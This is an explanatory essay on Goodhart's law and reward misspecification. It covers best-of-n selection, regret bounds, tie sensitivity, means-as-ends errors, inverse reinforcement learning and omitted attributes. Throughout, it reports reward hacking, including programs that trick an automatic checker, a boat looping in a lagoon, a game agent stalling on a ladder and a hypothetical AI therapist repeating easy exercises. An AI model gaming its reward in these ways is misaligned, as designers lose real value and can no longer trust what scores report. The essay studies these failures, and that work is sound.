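Two outcomes can earn the same reward and be worth different amounts, so U is usually not a function of R. Suppose an automatic checker gives a program R points, and U equals R if the program solved the problem honestly and 0 if it tricked the checker. If the share of honest programs falls linearly from 100% at R = 0 to 0% at R = 20, the average U at each level of R is R × (1 − R/20), which is the same quadratic curve as before.

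But the remedy is different. On the original curve, no outcome has a utility above 5. Among the programs that score 10, half have a utility of 10 and half have none, so a designer who can tell them apart can double the average utility by choosing only the useful ones, without changing R.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score.

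| Output | Usual probability | True quality | Spurious score | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the usual probabilities, the proxy's correlation with quality is about 0.88, but best-of-n selection with this proxy still lowers average quality when n is large. A single sample has an average quality of 0.743. With four samples the average rises to 0.844, because the first output is usually selected over the second. But the third output is selected whenever it is sampled, and it becomes more likely to appear as n grows. With 19 samples the average is slightly lower than with no selection, and with 100 it is 0.47.

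Khalaf and colleagues tried to predict the effect of selection from the average true reward at each level of the proxy. They expressed the proxy as a percentile, u, of the model's ordinary outputs. Their result depends on the slope at each end of the curve that plots average true reward against u.

| Lowest proxy scores | Highest proxy scores | Predicted effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
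| U rises with R | U rises with R | Steady improvement |
| U rises with R | U falls with R | Improvement, then decline |
| U falls with R | U rises with R | Decline, then improvement |
| U falls with R | U falls with R | Decline from the start |

Their theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger is too strong. Suppose the average U at percentile u is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. This curve rises at both ends, so according to the table U should improve steadily. Under best-of-n the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k), so the average U is 0.42 for one sample, 0.55 for four, 0.45 for 26 and 0.58 for 100, which means it turns twice. The proof goes wrong by applying a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with the strength of selection. A weaker claim does hold for best-of-n: U under selection turns no more often than the underlying curve does. A designer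 therefore can't predict how U will change from the ends of the curve alone and needs to know the whole curve.

The curve also depends on which outputs the model tends to produce. Best-of-n selects outputs only by R, so it does not change the mix of honest and dishonest outputs at each level of R. Training changes the model itself and may favour whichever kind is easier to learn. If it does, a curve the designer measured beforehand no longer applies.

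*A Model of Goodhart's Law* describes the turning point in terms of gradients. The gradient of R is the direction in which a small change to the agent's parameters raises R fastest. When U = f(R) and the parameters fix the outcome, the gradients of U and R point in the same direction before the peak and in opposite directions after it. In other cases the gradients can form any angle, and a small step along the gradient of R lowers U if that angle is more than 90 degrees.

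The post illustrates this with a small neural network trained on ten noisy data points. R is how well the network fits those ten points, and U is how well it does on fresh data. For the first ten passes through the data, the angle was below 90 degrees and both improved. Then the angle rose above 90 degrees, and performance on fresh data got worse. After about twenty passes, the angle hovered just above 90 degrees.

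### Rewarding closeness to a target

A non-monotonic transformation can also repair a reward. If U peaks at R = 10, the designer can reward the agent for being close to 10. For the quadratic example this repair is exact, because

R − R²/20 = 5 − (R − 10)²/20.

A reward of minus the squared distance from 10 is therefore a positive affine transformation of U, so it ranks all gambles over R as U does. Minus the plain distance also peaks at 10 and ranks certain outcomes correctly, but it can misrank gambles. A certain 14 is 4 points off target, while a coin flip between 10 and 17 is 3.5 points off on average. An agent that minimises plain distance chooses the flip, even though the designer's expected utility is about 3.8 for the flip and 4.2 for the certain 14.

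The target doesn't have to be exact. An agent that aims for 12 still achieves a U of 4.8, because the curve is almost flat near its peak. The loss in U is the square of the error divided by 20, so a target of 15 loses 1.25 and a target of 20 loses the full 5. Around a sharp threshold, overshooting and undershooting may reduce U by very different amounts. If U equals R up to 10 and then drops by 3 for each further point, a target of 8 gives a U of 8 and a target of 12 gives only 4, so a designer who is unsure of the threshold should aim low.

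A target sets how much R the agent collects but not how the agent collects it, so in the checker example, a program that aims for a score of 10 can still cheat to reach it.

### Keeping the total in the agent's state

If R is the total over a whole run, an agent that aims for a target has to know how much it has already collected. Suppose it gets a last chance to take 6 more points. With 2 points so far, it should accept, since U would rise from 1.8 to 4.8. With 8 points, it should refuse, since U would fall from 4.8 to 4.2. If its state doesn't include the running total, it can't distinguish the two situations. When both are equally likely, always accepting gives an average U of 4.5, and always refusing gives 3.3. An agent that knows its total averages 4.8.

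Adding the total to the state also lets the designer give U as reward step by step. In a run without discounting, each step's reward can be the change in U that the step causes, so the rewards add up to the final U. Accepting the offer of 6 points then gives a reward of 3 to an agent with 2 points and −0.6 to an agent with 8.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) developed general methods for such problems. They call the running total the agent's stock and start it at minus the target, so the agent aims to finish at zero. Each step adds the reward to the stock and divides the sum by the discount factor. With a target of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, a first reward of 1 changes the stock from −10 to (−10 + 1)/0.9, which is −10 again. The agent still needs 9 points at their original value, which takes 10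 points one step later.

Their methods also track the whole distribution of future returns, because a reliable 10 and a coin flip between 0 and 20 have the same average. They prove that the methods work for plain distance from a target even in endless discounted runs. They guarantee success for squared distance, or for the probability of exceeding a threshold, only in runs of limited length. A single trained agent could achieve various specific scores in the video game Pong, depending on the stock it started with.

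### Does utility have to fall?

The first of two claims that Armstrong distinguishes in *The reverse Goodhart problem* is that maximising R yields no more U than maximising U does. This is trivially true because nothing exceeds a maximum, but it applies only to agents that actually maximise. For example, the forgetful bird that Sorg, Singh and Lewis simulated ate far more worms when its reward differed from the designer's goal than when the two matched.

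Armstrong argues that the other claim, that strong enough optimisation of R makes U grow more slowly and eventually fall, isn't true in general. For any U that falls, he defines a mirror image, U′ = 2R − U, which differs from R by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the quadratic example, U′ is R + R²/20.

| R | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.95 | 5 | 0 | −15 |
| U′ | 1.05 | 15 | 40 | 75 |

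The two goals are almost indistinguishable at R = 1, but at R = 30 the result is disastrous for one goal and better than expected from R for the other, U′. Because R is an imperfect proxy for U′ and yet U′ never falls, the example refutes the general claim that optimising an imperfect proxy eventually lowers utility.

Armstrong also gives a more natural example, in which someone who cares about average welfare might use the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. This works less well than he suggests, because raising the minimum can lower the average. Suppose two people have welfare of 4 and 10, for an average of 7. If an agent can only raise the minimum by setting both to 5, the average falls to 5. The proxy does guarantee a lower bound, since the average is never below the minimum.

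Several commenters objected that the mirror-image goal is contrived, because designers choose R to track something they already want. One compared Armstrong's construction to drawing the bullseye after the shot. Armstrong replied that if R is simple, then U and U′ are about equally hard to define, so people who expect U to fall rather than soar must be relying on some knowledge about human values.

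Another commenter restated Goodhart's law to say that a correlation disappears under powerful optimisation unless something sustains it. The laws of physics, for example, sustain the relation between an object's mass and its number of protons and neutrons. A powerful optimiser goes to extremes, and a correlation in ordinary circumstances is no reason to expect one in extreme circumstances. The mirror image does not refute this version, because R is part of the definition of U′ and so stays correlated with it.

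But a lost correlation between R and U does not by itself explain why U would fall below its starting point. In a model with many parameters, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so small steps that raise R would leave U roughly unchanged. Competition for resources can lower U, as with x and y. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* suggests another cause, that U may start unusually high. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so most large changes make it worse for them.

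*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in one particular model, U must fall. A proxy can carry arbitrarily little information about the true reward and still improve on present performance, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. This supports the concern that U will fall, but the result depends on the model's assumptions, so it doesn't show that U must fall in general.

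### Armstrong's reasons for expecting a fall

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) begins with a case where single-minded optimisation is reasonable. A robot can stand on a left or a right square, with an empty square between them. It gives a 50.1% probability to the designer wanting it on the left and 49.9% to the right. It can't learn more, so it goes left and stays there for ever. This makes sense, even though it looks like a gross overreaction to a tiny difference, because alternating would waste time in the middle. Someone who favours the right would also approve of the rule of staying on the more probable side, if asked before anyone knew which side that was.

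He then lists what would make such behaviour harmful:

- The robot maximises only the likeliest candidate for U instead of the average over all candidates, weighted by their probabilities.
- The true U gets too low a probability, for instance because it is complex and the learning method favours simple rewards.
- The true U is harder to raise than the other candidates, so the robot puts its effort into the easy ones.
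- U has diminishing returns, but the robot treats it as linear.

To illustrate diminishing returns, Armstrong lets the reward for another turn on a square fall to 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there. The robot then keeps returning to both squares, whatever probabilities it assigns to them. Even if it is 90% sure about the left, after about 3,000 turns there a first turn on the right is worth more, ignoring the journey between them. He thinks human values work similarly, so a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both.

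Diminishing returns alone don't make U fall; there must also be a trade-off. Suppose U is √x + √y and R is x. If y is fixed, U keeps rising as x grows, but more and more slowly. If x and y must share 20 units, U rises from 4.5 at x = 0 to 6.3 at x = 10, then falls back to 4.5 at x = 20. With U = x + y and the same limit, U would stay at 20. Armstrong makes the related point that optimising the wrong candidate for U does less damage when some options serve several candidates at once, and more damage when the candidates oppose each other.

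His remedy is to give the agent all this knowledge. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables with diminishing returns. It knows five variables people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. If its objective covers only the known five, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the others. If its objective is the lowest value among all the variables people care about, it spreads the budget much more widely. A commenter doubted that any agent could do this calculation for as many variables as the real world has.

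Abram Demski's reply, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, questions whether averaging over candidates helps, since a mixture of slightly wrong utilities is itself slightly wrong. Under strong optimisation, a true utility with less than half the weight may get nothing. Suppose the true utility has a weight of 0.4, and two rivals satisfied by the same outcome have a combined weight of 0.6. If every utility is linear in resources, the agent gives all 20 units to the rivals. Armstrong answered that this depends on linearity. If each utility is instead the square root of the resources it gets, the best split gives the true one about 6 units.

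Rohin Shah, commenting on *When Goodharting is optimal*, objected to the premise that the agent can't learn anything more about U. He argued that if it can, committing to its current best guess is almost always a mistake. Armstrong agreed, but he thinks the most important problem arises when the true U is improbable or missing among the agent's candidates, because averaging over the others can't recover it.

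## How much a small error in the reward can cost

If the true U is missing from the agent's candidates, a candidate close to U might still give the designer almost as much utility. When the reward R is close to U everywhere, the designer can lose only a little utility. But if R and U are far apart, changing R by a few hundredths of a point can turn a good result into a terrible one.

### A limit on the loss

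Suppose R never differs from U by more than e, whatever the state and the action. In *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, Langlois shows that this limits the designer's regret. Let P be the best policy for U and Q the best policy for R. Write U(P) for the average utility per step under P, R(P) for the average reward per step, and so on. The regret of Q is

U(P) − U(Q) = [U(P) − R(P)] + [R(P) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − U(Q)].

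This holds for any two policies, because R(P) and R(Q) cancel. The first bracket is the amount by which R undervalues P, which is at most e. The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no policy earns more R than Q. The last bracket is the amount by which R overvalues Q, which is also at most e. The regret is therefore at most 2e per step.

With discounting, the weights on successive steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the regret in total return is at most 2e/(1 − γ). An error of 0.1 can reduce the return by up to 2 points if γ is 0.9 and by up to 20 if γ is 0.99, though returns are also about ten times larger in the second case.

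In general, there is no tighter limit. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 8.01 under U, and e is 1. Their rewards under R may then be 9 and 9.01 respectively, so the agent picks the worse option and the designer loses 1.99.

The designer can apply the limit to whichever reward equivalent to R is closest to U. In endless runs, for example, the proxy 2U + 10 is equivalent to U itself, so the limit is zero.

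However small e is, R can still rank policies in the opposite order to U, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. If U only ranges from −0.01 to 0.01 and R is −U, the two never differ by more than 0.02, but an agent that maximises R picks the worst policy available. The designer then loses 0.02 per step, which is within the limit of 2e = 0.04 but is the most that any policy could lose. A small e is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with the differences in utility that policies can actually achieve.

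### Where errors do the most harm

Only underestimates in states P visits and overestimates in states Q visits can add to the regret. If P never visits a state, R can be far too low there without adding to the regret. Langlois concludes that a designer who doesn't know how good a state is should guess low. Overestimates are harder to avoid where they matter, because the agent heads for states with high R, including those where R is too high.

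In the miniature boat race, R is correct everywhere except in the lagoon, where it gives 2 points per step for something worth nothing. R gives the correct value for keeping to the course, so the first bracket is 0. Keeping to the course scores 8 points less in R than crossing at once, so the second is −8. The boat that crosses at once spends 9 discounted steps in the lagoon, so R overstates the value of its policy by 18, which is the third bracket. The three add up to the regret of 10.

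P can be any policy the designer wants to compare the agent with, such as a person's, and not only the best policy. Suppose a person achieves an average utility of 6 per step. If R does not undervalue the person's behaviour on average, and overvalues the agent's by at most 0.5, then an agent that maximises R achieves at least 5.5. A comparison with a person is easier to check than one with the unknown best policy, because the designer can watch the person and score the results.

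Langlois sketches a way to train towards these conditions. The designer fits R to scored human demonstrations without underestimating any of them, and trains an agent on R. The designer then lowers R for whatever the agent did, as far as the human demonstrations allow, and repeats. Langlois calls this proposal very flawed and offers it only to show how one might use the limit. One problem is that it also lowers the reward for anything good the agent discovers that people don't do.

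Langlois also offers the rule of thumb that misjudging the value of the right things is usually much less harmful than valuing the wrong things. Suppose U is 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. A reward of 0.9 there has an error of 0.1 and still sends the agent to the right place. A reward of 1 somewhere else has an error of 1 and sends the agent to the wrong place. But the rule fails when the misjudgement is large. The self-driving reward valued the right outcomes, and its only error was a crash penalty of 1,000 points that should have been nearly a million.

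In a comment on the post, Manheim argued that the limit covers only regressional Goodhart, because it assumes a correct model of the system and no adversary. He is right about the model, because an agent that plans with a wrong model may miss Q, and the middle bracket can then be positive. But the algebra doesn't depend on what causes the errors in R. The other kinds of Goodhart matter because they make it unlikely that e is small everywhere.

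### Why a low average error is not enough

A designer can rarely check R in every state, and usually measures its average error on a sample. Abram Demski objected to Langlois's assumption for this reason. He thinks it more realistic to assume that the error is low on average over, say, the plans people might think of, but very large in a few cases where the agent exploits flaws in the proxy. A maximiser may choose those cases.

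Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 plans. The proxy reward R equals the designer's utility U for 999 of them, and the best of these has a U of 1. For the last plan, R is 2 but U is −98, so the average error across all plans is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The agent picks the last plan because it has the highest R, which leaves the designer 99 worse off than with the best plan. If the designer tested R on 100 randomly drawn plans, there would be about a 90% chance of missing the faulty one and finding no error.

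A low average error does limit the designer's loss if the test covers every option well enough. Let d be the average error and p the smallest probability that the test draws any given option. The errors on any two options can't add up to more than d/p, so the designer can't lose more than that in a single choice. Here d/p is 0.1/0.001 = 100, just above the actual loss. For discounted runs, the limit is d/(p(1 − γ)), where p is now the smallest probability of any state-action pair in the test data.

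This guarantee is of little use when there are many options. If an agent writes 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁸⁰ possible outputs, so p is at most 10⁻⁸⁰. The designer would need an average error smaller than that to get a useful limit. For any average error a designer could realistically measure, some output may have so little weight in the test data that R can be disastrously wrong about it.

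Training changes which states the agent visits, so a reward model may work for one agent and fail for another. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, studies "relearning failures", which appear when someone reuses a learned reward model to train a new policy from a random start. Earlier work mostly judged a reward model by the agent trained alongside it, but that agent's success may show only that the reward model was accurate in the states that agent visited.

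### Jumps at ties

Suppose policy A earns the agent a return of 1.00 and policy B earns 1.01, while the designer's utility U is 10 under A and −10 under B. The agent chooses B. If the designer adds 0.02 to the return from A, the agent switches to A and U rises by 20. Accidentally removing that 0.02 would lower U by 20 again, while the agent's return would fall by only 0.01.

The best achievable return in R changes smoothly as R changes, but the best policy switches abruptly when two policies tie. In the boat race, this switch happened when the lagoon's reward passed 10/9 of a point per step.

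Such a jump is consistent with Langlois's limit, because R was never close to U in this example. Adding a constant to R cannot bring it within 10 points of U for both policies. If R is within e of U everywhere, two policies that tie in R can differ by at most 2e per step in U. A large jump between tied policies is therefore possible only when R is far from U for at least one of them.

Random behaviour smooths out the jump. Suppose the agent chooses B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x/t)), where x is B's advantage in return and t is a temperature, with higher values making the choice more random. At a temperature of 0.1, adding 0.02 to A's return raises the average U from −0.5 to 0.5. At 0.001, the same change raises it from almost −10 to almost 10. The better the agent is at maximising R, the more sensitive the average U is to small changes in return near a tie.

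### Keeping a design away from ties

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a designer who influences an agent by adding bonuses to the agent's own reward, within a fixed budget. One application is network security, where a defender places fake hosts to lure an attacker away from real targets. The defender knows what outcome it wants but may not know exactly how the attacker values the fake hosts.

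In one example, an agent on a four-by-four grid can reach a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2. The designer may place a bonus on a square on the way to the lesser goal, and gains 1 point if the agent passes over that square. With a bonus of exactly 1, both routes earn the agent 3, so the designer gets 1 point or nothing depending on how the agent breaks the tie. With a bonus of 0.99, the agent always takes the route to the goal worth 3, and the designer gets nothing.

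With a budget of exactly 1, the designer cannot break this tie. With a budget of 1.2, the designer can offer a bonus of 1.2, so the agent earns 3.2 on the preferred route and still earns 3 on the other. Wu and colleagues define the margin of a design as the largest total change in the bonuses that leaves the agent's best behaviour the same. Here the margin is 0.2. They prove that if the agent misperceives the bonuses by less than the margin, the designer still gets the best possible payoff.

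A margin also helps when the agent sometimes makes mistakes. For one model of a partly random agent, Wu and colleagues guarantee the designer at least this share of the best payoff:

1 − 2t × ln(number of actions)/(b(1 − γ)),

where t measures the randomness and b is the gap in return between the agent's best policy and its next-best deterministic policy. With two actions, t = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, a gap of 0.1 guarantees about 86% of the best payoff. With a gap of 0.01, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

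To find a robust design, the designer first computes the best achievable payoff, assuming the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour. The designer then chooses the design with the largest margin among those that achieve this payoff. Wu and colleagues write both steps as linear optimisation problems with some yes-or-no variables, which standard software can solve. They prove that a design with a positive margin exists if and only if the designer can achieve the best payoff without spending the whole budget. In their experiments, this method made the designs more robust in every test case and needed a reasonable amount of computation.

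Some ties are harmless. When Wu and colleagues remove an obstacle from the grid, each route gets a twin that passes through the same bonus and ends at the same goal. No bonus can then make the agent's best route unique, but the designer doesn't care which twin it takes. In another example, the designer wants the agent to cross a particular square but can only place a bonus at the end of the route. Two routes lead to the bonus, and only one crosses the square. Changing the size of the bonus can't break this tie, even though the design has a positive margin when only the bonuses are considered. The designer needs a reward that still makes the agent prefer the route across the square when any part of the reward changes slightly, which may require a bonus on the square itself.

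This approach assumes that the designer knows U and can calculate each policy's value. The margin protects against mistakes about how the agent sees the reward, but not against mistakes about what the designer wants. If the designer chooses the wrong policy, a large margin would keep the agent following it despite small errors in the reward.

### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a kind of reward error that can be very harmful even when it looks slight. People often value something because it leads to something else. In the paper's introductory example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables, while one that assumes she wants to be healthy might look for healthier ice cream.

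They analyse an environment with three states. U is 0 in the common state, −1 at the means and M at the goal, where M is a large number. In each state the agent can move or stay:

- From the common state, moving takes the agent to the means with a small probability and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- From the means, moving always takes it to the goal.
- From the goal, it always returns to the common state.
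- Staying keeps it in the common state or at the means for as long as it likes.

Let M be 20 and the chance of leaving the common state 1 in 100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the goal. Each cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields −1 + 20 = 19 points of utility, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best the agent can do.

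Now suppose R equals U except at the means, where it gives 1 point (a twentieth of M) instead of −1. The cycle earns 21 points in R, or about 0.21 points per step. An agent that reaches the means and stays there earns 1 point per step.

| Policy | Common state | Means | Goal | Average R | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 98.0% of steps | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Go to the means and stay | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | −1 |

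An agent that maximises R stays at the means for ever, which is the worst possible policy for U. Its regret is about 1.19 per step. The largest error in R is 2, so Langlois's limit on the regret is 4. Subtracting 1 from R everywhere reduces the error to 1 and the limit to 2, which is still well above the regret. An error of 2 is small compared with the 20 points at the goal, but it is more than ten times the best average utility that any policy can achieve. The agent can collect the mistaken reward at every step, but can collect the 20 points only once in 102 steps.

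An agent that maximises R also switches policies abruptly, at the point where the two policies earn equal reward. It still pursues the goal when the reward at the means is 0.19, but at 0.20 it stays at the means, and U falls from 0.19 to −1. How easily the agent can leave the common state matters just as much. If the reward at the means is 1 and the chance of leaving is 1 in 2, a cycle takes four steps and earns 5.25 per step in R, so the agent pursues the goal. The same error becomes harmful once the chance of leaving falls below 1 in 19.

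Marklund and colleagues describe the error as a mixture of reward and value. A state's value is how much better or worse the designer can expect to do from there in the long run, compared with the best average. In the example, with the common state's value set to 0, the means has a value of about 18.6 and the goal about 19.8. The means is worth almost as much as the goal because it is one step away, whereas an agent in the common state has a long wait. A reward made up of 90% U and 10% value gives about 0.96 at the means, nearly the same as the proxy in the table. Even 6.2% value is enough to keep the agent at the means.

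Whether 6.2% counts as slight depends on the scale. With a large M, the value of the means is close to M, so mixing in a share b of value creates an error of about b × M at the means. The best attainable average is only about M/100, because the agent spends most of its time waiting. By the theorem, any fixed share of value leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and the chance of leaving is small enough. In the proof, Marklund and colleagues assume that M is above 9/b² and the chance of leaving is below b/3. For a 10% share, that means an M above 900 and a chance below 1 in 30. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since M was only 20 in the worked example.

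The theorem covers only this environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit but the states leading to them are easy to revisit and have rewards well below average. They leave a general theorem to future work.

The result also depends on how the designer uses the values. If the designer used them as potentials for reward shaping, the agent would gain 18.6 points on reaching the means from the common state and lose them again on its way round the cycle. It would earn no bonus for staying at the means, because the potential wouldn't change.

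### How human choices produce the error

The standard method for learning a reward from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour assumes that the probability of choosing a clip depends on the difference in total reward between the two. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clips end. If one clip shows a robot walking towards a treasure and the other shows a robot walking away from it, most people would choose the first, even though neither robot has reached the treasure. Under the standard assumption, people should be indifferent between these clips, so the method can only explain their choices by assigning reward to walking towards the treasure. Van Roy (2025) uses a similar example to show this problem in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*.

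Marklund and colleagues prove that the method can learn the value function itself, up to a constant. This happens when people judge a clip by the reward it collects plus the value of the state where it ends, each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states. The starting state contributes equally to both clips, so only the values of the states they lead to affect the choice. More data wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data.

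In the three-state example, moving from the means to the goal is worth only about 1.19 more to a person than staying put, because staying delays the goal by only one step. Under the usual formula for choices, the person prefers the goal about 77% of the time. The method therefore estimates that the goal's reward is 1.19 higher than that of the means, when the true difference is 21. An agent trained on the learned reward stays at the means. With a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state, this happens for any M above about 1.01, which includes nearly every case where the goal is worth pursuing.

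With longer clips, the learned reward becomes some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect the same bad result, but their theorem about slight mixtures assumes a particular formula that they doubt real learned rewards will follow exactly. They cite earlier experiments as evidence that people's feedback mixes reward and value. In one, people often rated an action by how it compared with the best available action rather than by its immediate result.

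The clearest example from a trained agent comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ended the game. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs. This is consistent with the reward model rewarding progress towards the key, but it is a single observation, not a controlled test. In another game, Private Eye, an agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues think this agent may have been earning reward for almost catching the suspect, which is a different mistake.

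Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, patients practise resisting a compulsion for increasingly long periods. A reward function learned from professional therapists' choices between transcripts might give credit for each short success. Because a cured patient stops coming, the system would collect more reward by repeating the easy exercise forever than by curing the patient. They accept that a well-intentioned provider would notice this and fix it, but they worry that another intermediate step could then cause the same problem.

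One remedy is to give the method a better model of how people choose. Van Roy describes scoring each clip by its reward plus the value of its final state, and learning both functions from people's choices. That would help only if people's expectations roughly match the model, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method can separate reward from value perfectly. A related idea is to replace the reward with a penalty for how far each action falls short of the best one. If the penalties are exact, this preserves the best policies. But Marklund and colleagues report that agents trained on approximate penalties did poorly in 2024 experiments by Knox and others.

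### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's actions rather than their stated preferences. It needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's policy depends on their reward. The three most common models assume that people act optimally, that they are more likely to choose better actions, or that they balance reward against a preference for acting randomly. Real people fit none of these exactly, so Skalse and Abate examined how much a wrong model can distort the inferred reward.

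One measure of the distance between two rewards runs from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. It first removes differences that don't affect the ranking, such as scale and potential-based shaping, so that rewards that are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders don't count as similar.

If the behavioural model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, then an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to an inferred reward that ranks policies in almost the opposite order to the true reward. For example, a person who slightly prefers tea might choose it 50.25% of the time, and one who slightly prefers coffee might choose tea 49.75% of the time. An observer who misjudges the frequency by half a percentage point can get the preference backwards.

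Such an error may not harm the designer much. If the person prefers one drink to the other by only 0.01 points, choosing the wrong one loses only 0.01 points. The danger is greater when a large difference in value has little effect on people's choices. People may choose almost at random between two medicines because they can't tell which one is better, and a method that assumes their choices are informed will infer that the difference hardly matters.

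Skalse and Abate also prove that there is no general guarantee if the method assumes a slightly wrong discount factor. Suppose the person uses 0.90 and the method assumes 0.91. Adding potential-based shaping of any size, calculated with 0.91, to the inferred reward doesn't change how well that reward explains the person's behaviour. Let state A have a potential of 0 and state B a potential of 10,000. A move from A to B then adds 9,100 points, and the move back subtracts 10,000. At a discount factor of 0.91 the round trip adds nothing, but at the person's 0.90 it adds 9,100 − 0.90 × 10,000 = 100 points. The method may therefore infer a reward that includes this shaping, and an agent that optimises it with the correct discount factor may go back and forth for ever.

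The same happens if the method is slightly wrong about the environment's transition probabilities, because redistributing reward over next states is no longer harmless. In both cases, the theorem rules out any guarantee that the distance is below 0.5, however small the mistake. But a wrong assumption about how randomly people choose does no harm in the standard models, because the method still infers the right ranking of policies.

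These are worst-case results, and they rely on every possible reward being a candidate. A method biased towards small or simple rewards would probably not add a potential of 10,000 for no reason. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidates might avoid some of the problems, but the designer would then have to make sure that the true reward is still among them. They advise designers to examine inferred rewards carefully and to combine behavioural data with other sources.

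## What happens when the reward leaves something out

Designers leave things out of a reward because they can't measure them or don't think of them. If an omitted attribute depends on resources that could also increase the reward, an agent that maximises the reward will take those resources away from it. The designer may end up better off than without the agent, or far worse off.

### Attributes that share resources

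Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of attributes, each of which adds to the designer's utility U. The proxy reward R rises with some attributes and leaves out at least one. Raising any attribute uses up a limited resource, and each attribute has a minimum value. The agent changes the world gradually and may take any route, as long as it eventually brings R to its maximum, or raises R without limit if there is no maximum.

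One example is a system that recommends content. The designers' utility, U, is the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only ad revenue and quality of engagement. In a simulation, U rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting value. The same happens when they reward any other pair.

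Whether maximising the proxy raises or lowers U depends on where the site starts. The best achievable U is 20, with each attribute at 5. If no attribute can go below zero, an agent that maximises the sum of ad revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and cuts the other two to zero, for a U of 14.1. This is a loss for a site that starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, where U is 16, but a gain for one that starts with 3 for each attribute, where U is 12.

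Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that R includes, so R would not yet be at its maximum.

### A logarithmic example

Suppose x and y are amounts of a resource that total 10 units. The designer's utility U is ln x + ln y, and the proxy reward R is ln x. The agent starts at x = 2 and moves resources from y to x.

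| x | y | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Between the last two rows, R rises by only 0.10 while U falls by 4.50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain such declines using an attribute's "sensitivity", the utility that one more unit of the resource would add through that attribute. Here the sensitivities are 1/x and 1/y. At the start they are 0.5 and 0.125, so moving resources to x raises U. At (5, 5) both are 0.2. At (9, 1) they are 0.11 and 1, so moving more resources to x lowers U through y far more than it raises U through x.

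Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising R must eventually push U below any given level. The first is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or has utility below that level. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

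The example shows how the proof works. (Strictly, the attributes are ln x and ln y, because the model allows attributes to take any real value.) Among the feasible states with a utility of at least 2.77, the highest x is 8. At (8, 2) the agent can still increase R by moving a little more from y to x, but every feasible state with a higher R has a U below 2.77. Compactness guarantees that the states meeting a given utility level include one with the highest R, and a low enough minimum for y guarantees that the agent can move beyond that state. To push U below −10, y has to be able to fall to about 0.0000045.

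Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, some proxy has a route along which R approaches its maximum, or grows without limit, while U keeps returning to at least a fixed level.

### When the designer ends up worse off

Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because it ignores how far the omitted attributes can fall. If y can't go below 3 in the logarithmic example, the agent stops at (7, 3), where U is 3.04. That is below the peak of 3.22 but above the starting value of 2.77, so the designer has gained.

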